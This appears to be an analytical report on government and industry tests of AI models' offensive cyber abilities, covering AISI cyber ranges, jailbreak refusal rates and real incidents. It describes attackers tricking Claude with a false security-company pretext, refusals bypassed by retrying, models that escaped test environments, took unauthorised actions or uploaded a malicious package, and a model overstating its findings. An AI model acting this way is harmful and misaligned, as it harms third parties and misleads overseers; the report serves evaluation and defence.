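A few undetected cases of cheating could still distort a time horizon, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. A model attempts each task five times, so its results on these six come from 30 attempts. Cheating in three of them would raise the success rate on those tasks by up to ten percentage points, but would raise the average over the whole suite by less than one point. However, 30 transcripts are few enough for AISI's staff to read them all closely.

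## Tests of complete network attacks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, where a model has to carry an attack through a whole network. In late 2025, models rarely got beyond the early stages. By December 2026, two OpenAI models were solving AISI's hardest range in every attempt that ran to the end.

### How errors add up over a chain of steps

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at every step, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

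chance of completing the attack = *p*^*n*

The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, has 32 steps. A model with 95% reliability per step would complete all 32 in about 19% of attempts, while one with 99% reliability would complete them in about 72%. Their single-task scores would look almost the same on a chart, but the second model would complete nearly four times as many attacks.

In practice a failure seldom ends the attack. When a command doesn't work, the model sees the error message and can try something else. If it gets *r* independent tries at each step, the formula becomes

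chance of completing the attack = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*)^*n*

The table gives the results for 32 steps.

| Chance of success per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Under 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | Over 99% |

A model that fails one try in five at each step would almost never complete a full attack if it couldn't retry. With three tries per step, it would do better than a model that is 99% reliable but can't repair its errors. So noticing and recovering from mistakes can matter more than making fewer of them. Until late 2025, models were poor at recovering, which helps explain why they did so much worse on ranges than on single tasks.

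Extra tries help only with steps the model can sometimes do. If models are as consistent on the steps of a chain as they are on single tasks, one step beyond a model's ability will stop it even if it does well on the other 31. Some mistakes also give no error message. If a model matches a password to the wrong computer, the mistake may not become apparent until much later, after the model has built a plan on it.

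A chain also requires skills that a single task hardly tests. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver knows roughly where the weakness is, because there is little else to look at. On a network, it has to decide which of many computers to focus on, and it may need a detail it found hours earlier. AISI knew this well before the Trends Report. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published in February 2025 (Ghanem, 2025), described the institute's move from adapted public challenges to its own ranges. AISI made the change partly because the older tasks lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do.

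### The nine-flag range of 2025

The Trends Report has one chart of results from tests on a cyber range. AISI set up a network of computers with nine flags to find, which together made up a multi-step attack, and published results for the first three. Models found the easiest of these increasingly often, but AISI reports that success rates on the other two remained low.

The chart makes models look closer to a full attack than they were, because AISI tested each flag in isolation. A model that failed at the first flag could still attempt the second. If results were independent and retries weren't allowed, a hypothetical model that finds the three flags 60%, 20% and 10% of the time in isolation would find all three in a row only 1.2% of the time, and would still have six flags left to find.

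### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small corporate network of about 20 computers in four subnets, which are sections of a network with limited connections between them. The solver starts inside the network and has to explore it and eventually take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI built a chain of weaknesses into the network so that the attack can be completed.

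In March 2026, AISI published a study of seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The following month, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

These averages allow a rough check on the simple chain calculation, which assumes that a model is equally reliable at every step and stops at its first failure. Under that assumption, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a reliability of about 95.3% per step. It would then finish about 22% of its attempts and have only a 9% chance of finishing none out of ten, which was its actual result. Mythos Preview's three finishes in ten imply a reliability of 96.3%, which would give an average of 18 steps, but its actual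 average was 22.

Both models therefore got further than would be expected from how often they finished, probably because a few hard steps late in the chain stop attempts that had been going well. Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure of this. If it is right, the number of steps completed is a poor guide to how close a model is to finishing, because going from 16 steps to 22 may be much easier than going from 22 to 32.

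In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. With so few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The newer version was probably better, since it also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete, but the difference between three and six successes could easily have been luck.

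AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. The Last Ones takes a human less than twice as long as the longest task in the narrow suite. Yet models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish it, 12 times the limit within which Mythos Preview solved the longest narrow task. Much of that difference probably comes from exploring the network, following leads that go nowhere and rereading a growing record of the work. A time horizon based on single tasks leaves out most of this extra token use.

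Mythos Preview was also not the only model to take over a whole simulated network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a team of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, took over two professional training ranges when no defender opposed them. One range simulated a technology company's network with 30 computers, more than The Last Ones has. But its weaknesses included default passwords and passwords reused across services, and the researchers used several agents together, whereas AISI measured one model's progress. Opus 4.6 did not finish The Last Ones, so a report that a model "completed a cyber range" means little without a description of the range and the agents.

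### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. These attacks can damage machinery or cut off a service, so governments worry about them more than about most data theft.

The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so AISI was careful not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. This is an example of the bottleneck problem, in which a failure partway through a chain gives no information about the steps after it.

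In May 2026, the newer version became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Models had now completed both of AISI's ranges within about two months of the study that introduced them. Cooling Tower and The Last Ones could still separate strong models from weaker ones, since even the best failed a good share of attempts, but they could no longer show whether a model would succeed against a network that someone had tried to secure.

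### How Zero Energy differs

AISI had been building harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

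The network has separate parts for corporate, management and research systems. Each part has its own forest in Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Each forest is self-contained, so an attacker who controls one part doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, the systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and endpoint protection software monitors the computers for malicious activity.

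The largest difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal. Its abstract for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that had been through an expert review of its security design and threat modelling, in which designers work out how an attacker might get in. A model could succeed only by finding an unintended weakness, and AISI had no guarantee that one existed.

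The models started on a machine with standard security tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for it. Their one objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. AISI gave them no hints and no internet access.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk security work and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

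### What the models did

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took five hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, and got more attention in headlines.

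If AISI counts tokens here as it does for single tasks, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attempts would have failed under the narrow suite's larger limit of 50 million tokens. This is relevant to AISI's caveat that the older GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence, but they don't prove that the model would always succeed. Its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, and GPT-6 Astra's, after 11 successes in 11 attempts, could be as low as about 72%. Even these low estimates are higher than the newer Mythos Preview's six in ten on The Last Ones, an easier range.

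AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Those ranges gave models less reason to do this, because an attacker who recognised the planted weaknesses could get through with known techniques. It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the test, and running the Astra models on The Last Ones would not settle it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network are better evidence that the models had improved.

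The jump from no successes to success on every attempt probably exaggerates that improvement. A range with a single goal gives no credit for partial progress, so a model just short of the required skill scores zero, as does a model far short of it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on a set of full attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is roughly a fourfold rise in the odds of success, which is a very large gain for one generation of models but much less extreme than a jump from 0% to 100%.

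The result still surprised AISI, which had misjudged how fast models would improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Thesis9 points out that some coverage made a meaningless comparison between the five months it took to build the range and the five hours it took to solve it. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, and a human team might also have broken in much faster than AISI could build.

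### How hardened the network was

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI had planned for them to break into outward-facing computers first and then move further in. Instead, the router let them reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold. Zero Energy therefore did not test whether the models could have broken in from outside.

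The error removed the whole first stage of the attack, and two models that solved the range every time might have done so less often with that stage in place. This limitation matters even though accidental misconfigurations are common in real networks and an attacker who finds one arguably deserves the credit.

AISI also had to turn off some of the Windows features that protect login secrets from intruders, because they didn't work well on its virtual machines. The computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many real companies are further behind on updates, so this gap makes the test easier but not unrealistic.

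The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users, no leftovers from older systems and none of the cloud services most organisations now rely on. This could make an attack easier, because an intruder has less to search through, or harder, because the intruder can't trick an employee or look for a forgotten, outdated server.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. It rated both Astra models Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI says the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating, and the second criterion fits what the models did. How strongly the results support the rating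 depends on whether a network with a misconfigured router and some protections switched off counts as hardened. The network was much better protected than The Last Ones, but AISI can't quantify how much harder it was to attack.

The test may also understate what the models could do for an attacker. AISI says better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker. The NCSC responded to the findings by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

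### How range results compare with single-task scores

Results on the ranges make the 2025 figures look less alarming and the 2026 figures look more alarming. When the Trends Report came out, models had a 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks and had achieved a first success at expert level, but they did poorly on the second and third flags of a nine-flag attack. A year later, models could complete whole attacks in a simulated network.

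The single-task scores ranked models in roughly the right order. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had the highest expert-level scores that spring, were the first two models to finish The Last Ones. But the scores did not reliably predict how often a model would finish. For a rough comparison, AISI put the best models' 80% time horizon at about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. On a curve of typical steepness (a *k* of 1), a model with that horizon would complete 20-hour tasks about 74% of the time.

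On The Last Ones, with up to twice as many tokens, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 30%. Chance could explain Mythos Preview's shortfall but is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's, unless GPT-5.5's own horizon was well short of 14 hours. A 20-hour attack therefore seems harder for models than a 20-hour puzzle, though this conclusion is based on 20 attempts at one range and a horizon that AISI had to extrapolate.

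AISI has too few ranges to calculate a doubling time, but Zero Energy shows that the improvement AISI measured on short, tidy tasks was not limited to those tasks.

### Defences missing from the ranges

The table compares the conditions in AISI's three named ranges. The Trends Report gives too little detail about the nine-flag range to include it.

| Condition | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
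|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Meant to be outside, but a set-up error gave access to internal systems |
| Route to the goal | Planted by AISI | Not planted |
| Automated defences | None | Endpoint protection |
| People or AI responding to an intrusion | None | None |

None of these ranges had a security operations centre, the team that many companies have to watch for intrusions and cut off infected computers or cancel stolen passwords. In the two older ranges, models also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. This matters a great deal in a long attack, because recovering from an error helps only if nobody reacts to it.

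If the hypothetical model that fails one try in five can retry without limit, it will always get through 32 steps eventually, after an average of eight failed tries. If each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the intruder out, the model completes only 45% of its attacks. If the chance is 30%, it completes 10%. In a real network, successful steps can set off alarms too, which would lower these figures further.

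The models in AISI's tests had little reason to avoid detection, so their behaviour there is a poor guide to how they would act if they had to hide. They might make fewer careless attempts and do better than the invented model. They might also have to work so cautiously that the attack took much longer. Zero Energy's endpoint protection tested a small part of this, since the models had to bypass or avoid it, but software that blocks known malicious behaviour is more predictable than a team that investigates.

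AISI has been planning defended ranges since at least early 2025, when Ghanem's talk included defensive tools among the features of its designs. In May 2026, AISI said it was adding active defences. The next version of Zero Energy will test models separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold, so that AISI can tell which models can break in and which can only move around well once inside.

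## What the results say about real intrusions

A high test score is evidence of danger to real companies only if several other things are true. The test tasks have to resemble the work of a real attack. The attacker has to get into the network, stay unnoticed for long enough, and know which steps have worked. The attacker also needs a model that doesn't refuse to help, and enough money to run it.

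An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a model that is already inside a certain kind of network can take it over 90% of the time. If it gets in only 20% of the time, and defenders throw it out in half of those cases, its chance of a complete break-in is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9%

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting in and a 90% chance of succeeding once inside, the overall chance of success is 9%. Raising the 90% to 99% would lift the overall chance only to 9.9%, while doubling the chance of getting in would lift it to 18%. AISI's tests mostly measure the chance of succeeding once inside.

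A 9% chance of a break-in might reassure a single company, but a government has much more reason to worry, because an attacker who tried 1,000 similar companies would expect to break into 90 of them.

### Why a 50% score doesn't make an apprentice

AISI's definition of apprentice level includes less skilled hackers for hire, but the 50% score from 2025 doesn't show that the best models had become as good as such a person. A model could score 100% at apprentice level without finding out about a victim, sending convincing messages to its staff, keeping access for weeks or getting the stolen files to a client, all of which a hacker for hire's job can also involve.

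A model tends to fail the same tasks every time, while a person who is stuck may learn the missing technique within a week. People can also turn down work that looks too hard, so a hacker who would fail half of AISI's tasks might still succeed at most of the jobs they accept.

In other ways, comparing models with people understates the harm models can do. A model less capable than an apprentice can still do more harm than one, because many copies of it can work at once. Suppose one company in 50 has a weakness that a certain model can exploit. A hacker with the same skills who needs a day for each company would break into one about every 50 days, while a thousand copies of the model, each attacking a different company, would break into about 20 in a single day.

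### How closely the tasks resemble real work

In its May 2026 post on doubling times, AISI wrote that the narrow cyber suite covers only some of the skills relevant to real attacks, and that its evidence did not show "how these capabilities will translate against defended, real-world systems". These limits apply equally to the three claims from 2025.

Researchers can check whether scores carry over to real intrusions by testing models on software flaws so recent that the models are unlikely to have read about them in training. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered material about the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder, since the original test had become too easy to separate strong models.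 Either way, the 100% score was a poor guide to how the model would do on new flaws. A score of 39% is still a concern for organisations that take three months to install updates.

### Getting in and staying unnoticed

AISI's two older ranges start the attacker inside the network, so they provide no evidence on how often a model could break in from outside, but incidents on real systems provide some. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that models can break into an organisation that leaves its passwords exposed, but they are much weaker evidence about whether models can break into one that doesn't.

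The evidence on avoiding detection is more encouraging for defenders. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on single tasks in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. But Astra scored only 52% on evasion tasks, and Sol scored 51%. One company's comparison of two models can't establish a trend, but it suggests that stealth doesn't automatically improve along with other hacking skills.

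An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. If a similar attack set off an alarm in its first hour on a Friday evening, and the security staff didn't see it until Monday morning, the attack would have finished more than a day earlier.

### Knowing which steps have worked

Unlike someone solving a capture-the-flag task, a real attacker has no program to confirm success, and being wrong about what has worked can set the attack back. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the attackers' model, Claude, often overstated its findings. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

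False reports are a particular problem when real successes are rare. Suppose a model examines 100 online services, five of which have a flaw it can exploit. It finds all five, but also wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of the other 95. The attacker has about 15 reports, and only a third are right. Trying them all means about ten failed attacks, any of which could alert the defenders.

Some steps are easy to check, since a password either works or it doesn't. Steps that call for judgement, such as deciding whether a stolen document is valuable, are harder to check.

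### Using a model without its safeguards

AISI often tests models with their safeguards disabled, but an attacker using the public version has to get round them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

This is a large improvement, but 8.5% is still high for someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a full attack needs the model's help with many steps. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so repeated attempts may make the model less useful to the attacker.

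Attackers can avoid these controls by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In AISI's July 2026 tests, the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Their safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach hacking ability comparable to that of the Astra models during 2027.

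### What an attack would cost

Cost is the weakest of these barriers. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, attacks on 1,000 companies would cost $168,000. If only 2% succeeded, the attacker would break into 20 companies at $8,400 each. A state could easily afford that, and a criminal would profit if each victim brought in more than $8,400.

The $168 is the cost of a successful attack on one simulated network, though, and failed attempts on larger networks could cost more. It also excludes the cost of paying people to choose targets, check results and turn stolen data into money, which may matter more to a criminal than the price of tokens.

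### RAND's study of novices and technical users

The research organisation RAND has compared people and AI agents on the same hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests. In the first, novices and more technical users, some with a security background, attempted capture-the-flag tasks. They could consult the leading chatbots of August 2025 and had eight hours for the harder challenges.

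AI assistance made no statistically significant difference in that round, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The chatbots may still have helped a little, because a small study can miss a modest benefit. But the result shows that a model can score well on hacking tasks without being much help to the people using it. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models were solving half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks on their own, yet people with chatbots were still getting stuck.

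In the second round, RAND gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models run commands on a computer. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

The models in the later round were newer, and they ran commands themselves instead of telling a person what to run. RAND's results can't separate the effects of these two changes. Running commands directly may well have had the larger effect, because a novice following a chatbot's instructions has to notice and describe each error before the chatbot can help fix it.

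RAND concludes that people without security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is a reasonable inference, but no novices took part in the second round. The researchers who ran the tool knew what the challenges involved and may have dealt with frozen processes more easily than a novice would. In at least one case, a model also built on progress another model had already made on the same target. RAND points out that attackers could exploit half-repaired systems in the same way. Because of this head start, the result understates the time and money the model would have needed on a fresh target.

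Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many systems that lack security updates, if they can't already. They also warn that their challenges had no active defenders and that testing only attacks leaves out what AI does for defence. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence about neglected systems than about companies with a working security team.

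### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company and gave it small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

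People still made the most important decisions, including choosing the targets, approving the move from exploration to attack, and deciding which data to take. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six such decision points per campaign. A day after publishing that summary, the company corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

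On AISI's ranges, the models of that period rarely got beyond the early stages of an attack. The division of labour between person and model helps explain how attackers could still use these models successfully. A model that is 95% reliable per step would complete a 30-step attack only 21% of the time if any mistake ended it. If a person checked its work after every six steps and had it repeat those six once when something had gone wrong, the chance of finishing would rise to about 70%, with only five checks.

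The poor range results of 2025 therefore didn't mean that models were harmless in practice. But the campaign doesn't show that a model could have done the work alone. If "a handful" means three to six, the group broke into 10% to 20% of its targets, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it would have broken into without AI. The group mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so it probably gained labour from Claude more than new techniques.

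Anthropic is also the only source for most of these details. It could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but less of what they did elsewhere. It noticed the campaign because the attackers were using its service, and no developer would have been watching if they had run an open model on their own computers.

### AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

By late 2026, evidence of AI in real attacks no longer came mainly from the companies that make the models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, on organisations in several sectors. The agency's account is in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were combining scaffolds built for legitimate security testing with cheap open models or model access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent scaffold, Artex,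 was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. They were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

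In *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, likewise described the flaws that attackers' agents were finding as unsophisticated and well understood. He was more concerned that the volume of attacks could overwhelm organisations.

If that is right, models' scores on apprentice-level tasks may matter more for attacks in 2026 than their scores on expert-level tasks. A model that can reliably exploit a simple mistake can do so at every organisation that has made it. The NCSC predicted roughly this in an earlier forecast to 2027, saying AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities and increase the number of attacks on systems without security updates.

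On 3 November, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The two findings can both be true, because AI-assisted attacks may have replaced some manual ones and investigators may have become better at recognising the tools. The NCSC's "marked rise" describes how attackers work and doesn't show how much additional damage they have done.

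### When models under test reached real systems

Several models have broken into real systems without any attacker directing them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did so during hacking tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

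These cases show that models can hack systems that weren't built or prepared for a test. But, as in the other incidents of that summer, simple methods were often enough, so the cases are as much evidence of weak security as of the models' skill.

An incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looks more serious. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, reports that in July 2026 a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network. The document also argues for faster American investment in AI for attack and defence, so its conclusion that AI has become "the attacker" needs some caution. If its account is accurate, though, basic methods can't explain the break-in.

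AISI's *Incident Report* describes the July incident, in which agents in 10 of 122 attempts took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but a human reviewer blocked it. The incident led AISI to tighten its own security.

The incidents show that models can break into some real systems without human help, but not how many systems are at risk or how often attacks on real companies would succeed. Developers disclosed these cases because something had gone wrong, and there is no count of the tests in which a model reached the internet and failed to break into anything.

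### The flaws in PHP

Finding a flaw in widely used software can expose far more organisations than breaking into a single network. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

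News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. But nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

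The episode is strong evidence that models can help skilled people find serious flaws in software that others have examined for years, but much weaker evidence about what a novice or an unassisted model could do. In The Record, Whitehouse similarly attributes the growing risk of exploitation at scale to AI tools used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". RAND's conclusion about novices concerns challenges that testers had prepared. Solving those is different from finding a new flaw in PHP, and probably easier.

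The lack of mass attacks is not strong evidence that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. They had only a few days, many sites were closed or already updated, and a careful intruder might go unnoticed for longer. The quick response may have prevented most of the harm.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same skill that lets a model break into a network can help the network's owner find the weakness first. The PHP researchers were working for the defence, and Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

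The number of flaws that software makers are fixing is a sign of this. Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said large technology companies were repairing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in one month. Horne also said the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an unprecedented scale, not that AI had invented new ways to attack.

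A fix protects an organisation only once somebody installs it. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install updates. If attackers need 10 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, the company is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts their preparation to 1 day, it is exposed for 13 days. The time exposed more than triples even though the number of flaws stays the same, and the company could avoid the exposure by installing the update within a day. The NCSC now recommends updating internet-facing systems within hours.

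Whitehouse has urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession and everyone has to install many fixes at once. This should make software safer in the long run, but at first it favours attackers wherever updates are slow.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have the advantage for now. According to Martin, Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely, and expects AI-assisted attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. One likely reason defenders are more constrained is that a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a payment system has harmed their own employer, while an attacker whose agent fails can move on to the next target.

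Safeguards can add to this imbalance. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during an attack, while attackers face no such constraint. Developers can reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders wider access. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak, which offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals and monitors how they use it. But an organisation that applies during an attack may get access too late.

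The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is therefore plausible for finding flaws, but less plausible for responding to intrusions. It also probably holds only for some organisations. A large software company can have models examine its code every day, but a small firm with one overworked technician may gain nothing while attacks on it become cheaper.

### Which objections Zero Energy weakened

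The December 2026 results from Zero Energy addressed some of the doubts about whether test scores carry over to real networks, but not others.

| Objection | Answer | Effect of Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Testers plant the weaknesses that models find | Real networks contain accidental weaknesses | Much weaker: AISI planted no route, and both Astra models found one |
| The simulated networks have few defences | So do many real ones | Weaker, although AISI had to turn off some Windows protections |
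| Models only repeat known techniques | Known techniques are enough for many real attacks | Much weaker: the models did original research and built tools |
| The model starts inside the network | Attackers can steal or buy a way in | Little changed, because a router error let the models reach internal systems |
| Nobody is watching for intruders | Many organisations respond slowly | Unchanged: no security team took part |
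| Safeguards would stop a member of the public | Open models catch up within months | Unchanged: AISI tested with cyber safeguards disabled |
| Defenders have AI too | Many can't yet use it as freely as attackers | Unchanged: the range had no AI defender |

According to Zorz, the test also required the models to recover only a scrambled form of one administrator's password. A thief would still have to find and remove the valuable data, and a saboteur would have to disrupt the company's work. Administrative control makes theft and sabotage much easier, but both give an attacker more chances to make a mistake or attract attention.

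After testing GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion than a perfect record on Zero Energy might suggest. It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's and Irregular's findings don't necessarily conflict, because a network can follow many good practices and still be easier to attack than Irregular's best-protected targets. But the difference is a reason not to treat Zero Energy as a stand-in for the most secure organisations.

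Thesis9 reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during 2026. The phrase fairly describes the models' technical skill, but not necessarily the danger to a particular company, because a good security team could make the real success rate lower than in the test.

The NCSC's December post, by Peter Haigh, calls for action from all organisations. But according to KBY Technologies, the agency says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. The agency thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. Those most at risk fall short of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, or of the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The agency thinks such attacks would probably be detectable.

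This conclusion is more useful than a single verdict on whether AI can hack real companies, because it separates organisations by how well they protect themselves. That is also the main difference between the real systems that models have already entered and the hardened targets that GPT-6 Astra failed against. The agency doesn't say what proportion of organisations is vulnerable, and it can't be estimated from AISI's tests. Estimating it would require testing models, with permission, against a representative sample of real networks whose security teams were free to respond.
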